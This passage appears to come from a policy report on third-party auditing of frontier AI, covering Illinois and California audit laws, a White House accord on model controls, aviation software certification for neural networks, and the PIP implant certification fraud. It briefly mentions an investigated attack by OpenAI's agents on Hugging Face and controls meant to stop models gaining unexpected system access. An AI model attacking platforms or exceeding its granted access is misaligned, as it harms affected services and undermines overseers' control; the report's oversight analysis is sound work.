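The measures that AAL-4 adds depend less on the architecture. They include hardware that can prove what software it is running, unannounced inspections, and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. These would work in much the same way for the port system. Interviews and reviews of management decisions, which auditors use at every level, would also transfer. Analysis of the model itself transfers worst, and it grows most at AAL-2 and AAL-3.

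The hardware checks suit large training runs in known data centres, which gives them a different weakness. If a new architecture needed little compute to train, a dangerous run might fall below the size that auditors had agreed to track. The port system does some of its learning on customers' machines, so the auditors would have to monitor those as well.

All of this describes the upper levels as designed. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. In the near future, the developer of a new kind of system would therefore face an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2, and the auditor would first have to develop suitable tests.

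### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by making annual audits mandatory (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

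The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large developers as California's SB 53, so it could apply to the maker of the port system. A developer that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, summarize the risks of internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit need not cover the deadlines for reporting incidents to the state, which are in another section.

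The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. Because the developer writes its own framework, as in California, an auditor could find that it had fully complied with a weak framework. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework's commitments were strong enough.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and make the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises. The Act does not expressly mention access to the models, so a developer and its auditor could disagree about whether a test is reasonably necessary. An audit that met the legal minimum might involve less testing than AAL-1 or nearly as much review of records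 as AAL-2.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Brundage and colleagues propose sometimes giving regulators the full report. A developer that fails to have an audit faces the same maximum penalties as under New York's RAISE Act.

Under the Act, the developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Years of work on language models would probably meet this requirement even if the auditor had never tested anything like the port system.

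Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act does not name any. In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established set of rules. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no accepted audit criteria that were detailed enough. They cite AEF-1, a first standard for evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, which covers matters such as conflicts of interest, the evaluator's access, and limits on what the evaluator may publish. An Illinois auditor could adopt it voluntarily.

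### California's verifiers and the White House accord

California has started by setting qualifications for AI auditors, but it does not require developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject, according to CIO Dive, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says he signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. That bill creates a voluntary system of independent verification organizations, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. These organizations will need appropriate expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The state will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

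SB 813 would require California to certify verification organizations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. A second bill, AB 1405, calls for a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. Illinois's audit duty starts on the first of these dates, a year before the register is due. Illinois does not require its auditors to be certified or registered in California, though a developer could choose one that is.

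On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. The National Law Review describes its four layers: a company monitors its models with internal controls during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees both sets of reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty.

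CNA (2026) reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce a process for controls that keep its models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors should be in place a month before the deadline for the standards that they would presumably check. That month could be useful if a company asked its auditor to criticize a draft, but an auditor who helped write the standards would later be judging their own work.

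The accord's duties would mostly apply to a new architecture. It lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or gain unintended access to systems as concerns. Like NIST's Generative AI Profile, it does not list injury by a moving machine. The accord sets no criteria, test methods or reporting requirements for auditors, and companies need not publish their audit results.

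Before the accord, two developers had already promised to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could watch managers make decisions, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at AAL-3. That level also requires that evaluators have authority to examine any area of concern and are paid by a source other than the audited company. Evaluators who worked in the building but saw only documents the company had chosen would be closer to AAL-1.

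### Who checks the auditors

Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires. Two developers could both keep the commitment even if one's audit was far more rigorous. A firm might also help design a company's safeguards and then assess them, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules for auditors, and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

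Audit firms have a commercial interest in this argument. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as Desai discloses, and a rule requiring accreditation would keep out some of its competitors. But the lawyers writing in the National Law Review also consider the missing rules the accord's main weakness, and Brundage and colleagues called for auditors to be accredited months before the accord existed.

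Schuett and colleagues make the main argument for leaving things open, which is that detailed rules go out of date. The National Law Review likewise expects a duty to have effective controls and independent testing to last longer than a law prescribing every technical safeguard. This is a good reason not to write a fixed list of tests into law. But it does not answer Desai, because rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of scope and quality review mention no technology and would apply equally well to an auditor of the port system.

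Auditors' competence is harder to regulate in this way, because passing an exam on auditing language models would not show that an auditor could test a planner. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic qualification with endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity or capability testing. An accreditor could then add an endorsement for a new kind of system without changing the basic qualification. But it would need examiners who already understood that system, and early on most of them would probably work for the system's developer.

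Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to create a non-profit body to oversee the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to oversee the auditors of listed American companies. The new body would set standards subject to government approval, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It might check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the conclusions.

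Payment is a further problem. Field experiments in other industries support Coglianese and Lazer's concern about certifiers paid by their clients. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and did no other work would receive about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or auditors with other kinds of client. They also want progress by the end of 2026 towards having someone other than the developer pay.

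Auditors may also depend on a developer for computing power. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. That sum falls within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. If such a model overlooked or misreported something in the records, the auditor would need another way to catch the error, such as having people read a random sample of the records or repeating the analysis with another company's model.

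## Aviation software certification when neural networks arrived

Engineers who write aircraft software have had detailed criteria to meet for decades, while auditors of frontier AI still have few settled ones. The American standards body RTCA issued the first version of DO-178 in 1982. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the current version, DO-178C, as the usual way to show that software is fit to fly. Manufacturers now also want to use neural networks, for example to detect obstacles in poor visibility. This tests the argument that a mature process standard can carry over to a new architecture.

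### Levels, objectives and a failure rate nobody can test

Engineers first assign software a level based on what would happen if it failed. Level A covers software whose failure could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, and Level E covers software whose failure would not affect the flight. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that the target behind Level A is to make a catastrophic failure so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, each of those 100 failures may happen at most about once in 10^9 flight hours.

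Testing cannot confirm such a low rate. By the calculation used for the forklifts, a manufacturer would need three billion failure-free flight hours to be 95% confident, which would take 100 aircraft 10,000 years. By Coglianese and Lazer's criteria, this is a strong case for regulating management. Accordingly, under DO-178C, manufacturers must provide evidence about how engineers built and checked the software.

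The standard sets objectives, which state what engineers must achieve and mostly leave the method to them. Rushby counts 66 in DO-178B, the 1992 version. All 66 apply at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and configuration management, which tracks the exact version of every file. Engineers must also provide traceability by linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For some objectives, someone outside the development team has to do the checking.

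Much of the oversight falls to Designated Engineering Representatives, who are employed by the manufacturers and approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest. But these engineers know their own systems better than an outside reviewer would, and the arrangement gives the FAA more reviewers than it could otherwise deploy.

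DO-178C is process-based in that approval depends on the work engineers did rather than on a measured failure rate for the software. But it covers the product itself in much more detail than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A reviewer can pick a line of Level A code and ask which requirement it serves and which test exercised it.

### New languages and methods

Methods of writing software change faster than aircraft do. Rushby found that the parts of DO-178B about aircraft functions had stayed current, while the parts about programming and testing were hard to apply to new techniques. These techniques included automatic generation of code from models; object-oriented languages, which organize a program around bundles of data and operations; and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification.

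DO-178C dealt with these three developments through supplements, separate documents that each adapt the objectives to one technique and leave the core text unchanged. NIST later did much the same for AI with its profiles. Adapting the DO-178C objectives was fairly easy, though, because each technique still started from requirements written by people and produced a program or model that other people could read.

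A manufacturer can also propose its own way of meeting an objective if it satisfies the objective's intent. Rushby points out that the intent of most objectives is not written down. That omission caused arguments over conventional software, and it became a bigger problem when neural networks arrived, as one of the testing objectives shows.

### Five tests instead of sixteen

At Level A, tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which measures how thoroughly they exercise the program's structure. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written largely by engineers from NASA, the FAA and industry, explains why aviation relies on such measures. It says that nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality, and that drawing conclusions without trying every possible input is risky. Coverage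 at least gives engineers a way to judge whether their testing is complete.

A decision in a program often combines several conditions, each true or false. Under the definition by Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, tests must show that every condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. Take a program that controls a thrust reverser, the device that directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. The reverser may open only if four conditions all hold, and five tests are enough:

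| Test | Left wheels on ground | Right wheels on ground | Engine at idle | Pilot selects reverse | Reverser opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Tests 2 to 5 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and each time the outcome changes. Trying every combination would take 2^4 = 16 tests. A decision with *n* conditions has 2^*n* combinations, while MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, according to LDRA, a company that sells testing tools. For 20 conditions, the minimum is 21 tests instead of 1,048,576.

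The measure also reveals code that should not be there. Suppose a programmer left in a fifth condition, a maintenance override that opens the reverser even in flight. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, which do not include an override, so no test would switch it on. But they measure coverage on the code, so coverage would fall short of 100%, and someone would have to find out what the extra condition was for.

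Rushby identifies three purposes that MC/DC can serve: making engineers test the code thoroughly, forcing them to write requirements about as detailed as the code, and exposing code that no requirement calls for. A substitute that achieved only thorough testing would lose the other two benefits, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Full coverage from a single image

Suppose a neural network uses a camera image to detect whether a runway is clear. In a simple design, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. The code for this is a few loops and one comparison with zero.

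A single image is normally enough to cover that code fully. The program runs each loop to the end and makes the comparison thousands of times, getting both answers. Because each decision contains only one condition, this satisfies MC/DC. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, confirm in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can achieve 100% coverage of a network.

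If engineers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the coverage report would almost certainly look the same. The report therefore gives no evidence that the network can recognize a truck on the runway, even less so in weather absent from its training data. Testing every possible input is also infeasible. For greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits.

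Traceability fails in a different way: an engineer can trace the loops to a requirement to carry out the network's arithmetic, but nobody can identify the weights that make the network report a vehicle, or show that those weights do nothing else. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies writing new rules for aviation, attributes this to a machine having developed the low-level design. Much of what the network should do is also only implicit in its training examples, so there are no detailed requirements to trace the weights to.

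For a neural network, the traceability objective is nearly impossible to meet and the coverage objective is trivial. The trivial objective is more dangerous, because a company that cannot trace its weights has to tell the regulator, while a company with 100% coverage has a perfect record that no longer means anything. The argument that process standards carry over to new architectures does not address this problem, since the coverage requirement still applies and the developer can still meet it.

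### The parts that carried over

Configuration management is still essential, and its scope has grown. Engineers need to know which training data, settings and software produced the network on the aircraft, or they cannot reproduce it or find the cause of a fault. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists configuration control among the evidence it expects for AI, along with familiar activities such as validation and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

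Independence also carries over. Different people must still do the checking, and engineers must now also test the network on data they did not use to train it. Problem reporting needs little change because, in the approach SAE International and EUROCAE describe, a network in service is software and may have open problem reports like any other. DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the network. After converting the network for the aircraft's much smaller computers, engineers must also check that it behaves as it did in training.

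The first American approval that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe combined old and new evidence. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The network is Level D software because the pilot decides whether to take the advice. Collins described the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results to the FAA, and the two then agreed on a method of compliance for this function alone. Although the network was only a small part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax its requirements.

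Collins and the FAA chose this function because little could go wrong. The case shows that a regulator can fit a trained network into an existing process, but the network was small, its task was narrow and a person checked its output.

### What EASA and the standards bodies are adding

EASA's main addition is "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) reported that in 2021 the agency proposed moving the focus of assurance to the data and the learning process. The developer must show that the data are complete and represent the conditions of use, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on data it has not seen. EASA called guaranteeing performance on unseen data the main challenge.

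The agency has set out its expectations in concept papers, which offer guidance while it prepares rules. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, has been working on a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would fill the gap between system-level standards and DO-178C. In August 2025 the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments on a draft and hoped to publish in June 2026. By late October 2026, the web page for WG-114, EUROCAE's half of the committee, still listed a draft.

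| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves out or postpones |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Mainly supervised learning that ends before use; AI that assists or cooperates with people | Full treatment of reinforcement learning; advanced automation |
| EASA concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Not yet final |
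| EASA's first proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) | Comments closed in March 2026; responses pending | General requirements for supervised and unsupervised learning | Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI |
| ARP6983/ED-324, issue 1 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning that ends before use, up to Level C | Levels A and B; reinforcement learning; learning in operation |

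In supervised learning, a network learns from examples with the correct answers attached, while in reinforcement learning it learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) lists the kinds of learning that the first proposal covers. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) announced the wider scope of its third concept paper, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the state of the rules in September. The joint committee has left reinforcement learning to the second issue of its standard, and EUROCAE does not expect even an analysis of the gaps until June 2027.

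SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limit at Level C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The failure rates are another reason for caution. Rushby's figures imply a target of about one failure in 10^5 hours for the failures Level C covers, and one in 10^7 for Level B. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could gather the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for Level C in one year, but would need a century to gather enough for Level B.

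A version of the forklift planner that flew cargo drones would fall outside the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 because it keeps learning in use. The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and intends to start with networks that no longer change. The company could freeze the planner before selling it, but if the planner had been trained by reinforcement learning or on unlabelled video, it still would not be covered until a later issue.

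Missing guidance restricts deployment more in aviation than under the AI laws. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept no machine learning in Level A or B components. Under SB 53, a developer that does not know how to test a new kind of system can still release it if its own framework allows. Aviation's rules have been slow to adapt, but they keep the untested technology off passenger flights while the committee works on guidance.

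### Whether the standard makes aircraft safe

All this effort assumes that DO-178C is worth extending. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, questioned the evidence for standards of this kind, which require more rigorous work at higher levels. He asked how far anyone could show that the risk varies with the level. Rushby later raised the same problem. Regulators want a lower failure rate at Level A than at Level B, but the objectives mainly require more evidence that the code is correct, and it is unclear how that evidence leads to a lower failure rate.

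One answer that Rushby discusses is that the evidence bears on whether software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Checking can't prove that software is perfect, but more checking can justify a higher probability that it is. If software is either perfect or faulty, a higher probability of perfection means a lower overall probability of failure. This explains how the levels could work but doesn't show that they do.

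Civil aviation's safety record is the best argument for DO-178B. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that no one had attributed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to a software failure. He found this "comforting and surprising", because the industry had no public data on defect rates at any level. He also cited an analysis of military aircraft software that found no significant difference in anomalies between Levels A and B. MC/DC is the one objective DO-178B adds at Level A, so this result casts some doubt on its value, although an anomaly that a software tool flags may never cause an accident.

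Daniels made the same point about the record on a mailing list on 26 October 2018. Three days later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Investigators criticized the system's design and the assumptions behind it, but the software had done what its requirements specified. Whether this counts as a software failure depends on the definition, but it fits a pattern Daniels described in 2014, in which most computer-related incidents came from software that correctly implemented unsafe requirements. DO-178C is good at checking code against requirements but much less effective at checking whether the requirements are right.

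The record may also have other causes. Martyn Thomas (2018), replying to Daniels on the list in *A small taste of what we're up against*, pointed to aviation's resilience when individual components fail and to manufacturers' strong economic incentives to go far beyond the standards. Rushby mentions careful accident investigations, slow change, and a small number of experienced companies. Pilots can also compensate for failures. Daniels recalled that when a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777, the pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally.

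By 2014, McDermid thought it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents, because accidents are too rare and the skills of engineers and managers also affect the result. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), he proposed judging a standard by how much it reduces uncertainty about the requirements and the code. Experts, students or companies could test whether a standard's higher levels remove more uncertainty than its lower ones. Daniels suggested a more direct experiment, in which teams would check the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects they found.

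The safety record is good evidence that DO-178C works in combination with the pilots, companies and investigators around it. The record can't show how much of that safety comes from the standard, so an AI developer that copied the standard's objectives without the surrounding system would have little reason to expect the same results.

### Arguing from the product

In 2001, McDermid proposed instead to rely more on evidence about the product itself. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly developed the idea in *Software Safety Arguments* by sorting the kinds of evidence that can support an argument about a particular system. In this kind of safety case, the manufacturer sets out its claims about the system, its evidence, and why the evidence supports the claims.

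Writing out the argument would have revealed the problem with MC/DC. McDermid's own 2014 example of such an argument is that software meets its safety requirements because it has passed requirements-based tests and achieved MC/DC. This depends on the assumption that such testing shows the software meets its requirements on every path through the program. The assumption is false for the runway network, because one image can complete MC/DC while other images change which totals fall below zero and so take paths that no test has tried. A checklist lets an engineer record 100% coverage without examining that assumption.

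Rushby expects safety cases to suit unusual systems better than a general standard, but warns that a single team may write a bad safety case; a standard at least collects the experience of a whole industry. A review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

The same dispute has resurfaced over ARP6983/ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes development processes over evaluating the deployed network. The FAA wants developers to show, among other things, how large the network's errors are likely to be, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

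A regulator would learn far more about the runway network from this evidence than from a coverage report. If the network made no mistakes on 30,000 independent images, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the network errs on fewer than one in 10,000 images taken in the same conditions. The figure would not apply to snow if none of the images showed any, and 30,000 consecutive frames from a single landing would not be independent. The figure would be worthless if engineers had trained the network on the test images. To rule that out, the regulator would need to see, through configuration records and independent review, how the manufacturer had kept its datasets apart.

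## The PIP breast implants: a certified quality system and an untested product

Good records would help a regulator decide whether to believe the runway network's test results. A certifier approved the records and procedures of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, for more than twelve years without testing the implants. For over seven of those years, PIP filled many of its implants with an industrial silicone that its approved design did not allow.

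### How PIP kept its approval

Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, a manufacturer needed a CE marking to sell in Europe. For high-risk devices, it also needed the approval of a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to assess manufacturers. PIP could choose its notified body and chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system and, from 2004, examine a file describing the implant's design. These checks went further than certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which involves no approval of a product's design.

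TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in October 2002, March 2004 and December 2007. Criminal investigators found that PIP began using the unapproved gel in October 2002, the month of the first renewal. These dates come from two judgments that France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, issued on 25 May 2023, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) and *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023). The gel cost a seventh as much as medical silicone, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017).

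The EU then moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so PIP had to submit its design for approval. The file named a medical gel from Nusil, an American supplier. PIP applied on 25 February 2004, and TÜV approved the design 19 days later. By then, PIP had been using a different gel for more than a year.

Accounts of the audits differ. German judges counted eight visits between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). By their account, TÜV announced every visit in advance, never inspected PIP's business records and never had the implants examined. In the French proceedings, TÜV counted 13 audits, which Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* dates from October 1997 to January 2010. The longer period explains part of the difference in number. But the French courts also found that the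 auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department and read its orders for raw materials, which contradicts the German finding on business records.

PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but left the entries for Nusil gel unchanged. The remaining entries showed that purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants. This mismatch was a clue, but an auditor who only checked that a few orders were complete would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was the missing orders. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

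The auditors recorded other serious and recurring problems, with sterilization and with how PIP handled complaints and reports of harm, but they played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certification. Most of the auditors worked for TÜV's French subsidiary, which had done business with PIP since 1997. The Cour de cassation accepted that the subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP and even set the certifier's fee.

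Reports from doctors and patients gave little warning either. TÜV cited figures from Afssaps, the French health products agency, that put the rupture rate of PIP's silicone implants at around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007. That rate was about average for the industry and rose only at the end of 2009. The reports probably understated the problem, since a British review in June 2012 found that PIP implants ruptured about twice as often as others, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

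Afssaps inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a gel other than Nusil's. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court eventually convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

Estimates of how many women had PIP implants range from 300,000 worldwide, in an earlier article in Le Quotidien du Médecin, to 400,000, in DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*. About 30,000 of them were in France, where more than 18,000 had their implants removed. The French agency recorded over 7,500 ruptures. PIP used the unapproved gel in only part of its production, so not all of the women received it.

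### What the certifier had to do

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second held that regular, announced visits were enough as long as nothing suggested improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a certifier.

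In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier had to inspect the manufacturer's premises, return periodically, examine the design file, and satisfy itself that the manufacturer was following the approved quality system. The certifier could also visit unannounced, test products and demand any information it needed, but it had no general duty to do any of these things.

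The certifier's discretion ended when there was evidence that a device might not comply with the directive. It then had to "take all the steps necessary" to establish whether the manufacturer could keep its certificate. The Court reasoned that the certifier's duties would mean nothing if it could ignore such evidence.

A certifier that sees only what the manufacturer shows it, on agreed dates, is unlikely to find evidence of fraud, and under this rule it has no duty to look further without evidence. Schmitt's argument, and later the French cases, therefore depended on whether PIP's ordinary business records should have made TÜV suspicious.

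The Court also held that the certifier's work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled against Schmitt. It held that certifiers need not inspect product quality themselves and may rely on the manufacturer's data, DW reported.

### The French rulings

French courts also disagreed at first. The commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in November 2013, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in October 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal court had failed to ask whether PIP's accounts would have shown that its gel purchases bore no relation to its implant sales.

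An AI auditor could also make TÜV's defence. TÜV argued that professional standards, including the 2006 version of ISO/IEC 17021, called for periodic audits and sampling. AI certifiers now follow a later version of that standard. TÜV also said that comparing gel with implants would have been complicated, because PIP bought seven other silicone gels from Nusil, kept stocks and sometimes cancelled orders. It saw no reason to attempt the comparison unless it already suspected the gel. It added that auditing a quality system is a different job from examining a design, so its auditors did not need to know the design file.

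The Cour de cassation rejected this defence in both judgments of May 2023. In one, it upheld the finding that PIP's buying no approved gel for a whole year, while making about 20,000 implants, was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, and Nusil could have confirmed it by stating how much gel it had delivered. In the other, the court upheld the view that TÜV could not use its sampling method to deny the recurring problems it had found.

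Hindsight may have influenced the two judgments, since the mismatch is easier to see once the fraud is known. But leftover stock is a poor explanation for a year without purchases when purchases had been falling since 2002. TÜV's lawyer had also pointed to a January 2021 ruling in TÜV's favour by the Versailles appeal court, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

The Cour de cassation overturned parts of both decisions because their reasoning about dates was contradictory. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. The appeal court in Paris had held TÜV liable to a distributor only from September 2006, although the suspicious purchasing figures could have been seen in 2004.

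Most payments had until then been provisional. In its press release *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence reported that it had accepted 13,456 claimants, with a provisional payment of €3,000 each. It rejected another 6,205 whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the Cour de cassation ruled twice more in 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

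On 29 January 2026 the Toulon court made final awards of between €6,000 and €47,000 each to 371 women, most of them British, the news agency EFE reported. Their lawyer expects more decisions over the next two years. The prospect of liability may make certifiers more careful, but these awards came almost 16 years after the fraud was discovered.

### Unannounced visits, samples and quantities

In September 2013, without waiting for the courts, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. It said auditors should take a recently made device, preferably from the production line, check it against the approved file and test it if necessary. They should also compare the quantity of key materials with the number of finished products.

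The recommendation was not binding, and Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that *Schmitt* had made it unclear whether notified bodies still needed to make such visits. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which has applied since May 2021, settled this by requiring them to visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample from production during the visit. For devices in the highest risk class, their regular surveillance must also include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a comparison of quantities.

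An unannounced visit would have worked at PIP because staff would have had no time to hide the drums of industrial gel. Testing samples of the implants would have worked even if staff had hidden the drums. If half the implants in a year's production contained the wrong gel, a random sample of five would have about a 97% chance (1 − (1/2)^5) of including at least one of them. An auditor could have read all of PIP's purchase records without finding the industrial gel, because PIP had edited them.

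Comparing quantities is easier to defeat, because a manufacturer that expects the comparison can forge orders, or buy the approved gel and resell it. The figures for Nusil gel were accurate partly because nobody was comparing them with production. The supplier's delivery figures are better evidence against forged orders because the manufacturer does not write them.

All of these fixes gave the certifier evidence that PIP could not alter before an audit, such as the gel in an implant, the factory on an ordinary working day, and another company's sales, and none of them required a better-written quality system.

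### How far the case applies to AI

Two of the repairs would carry over fairly well to the company that makes the port system. An auditor could arrive unannounced and see which version was running the cranes. The auditor could also compare the company's computing power with the work it declares, much as TÜV could have compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it made. If the company has 20,000 chips, each able to perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 in a year. If its records account for only 10^26, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 60%. The chips may have been idle, and electricity bills or a cloud provider's invoices would help to check whether they were.

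Testing a sample would be much harder with an AI crane controller than with a breast implant. PIP's design file named the gel, and a laboratory could tell whether an implant contained it, so the auditor would not have needed to work out from first principles whether a new silicone was safe in the human body. An auditor who took a controller from one of the port's cranes would have no accepted specification to compare it with and no accepted test to run. Even if the controller differed from the version its developer had evaluated, the difference would not be a sign of fraud.

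The rule in *Schmitt* would be weaker for the same reason. A certifier has to investigate when evidence suggests that a product does not comply, but it can recognise such evidence only if it knows what a compliant product looks like. Anyone who knows that implants contain gel would be suspicious if a manufacturer bought none for a year. But if the port system's prediction errors doubled over a month, the system could be becoming dangerous, or the port could just have started handling a new type of container.

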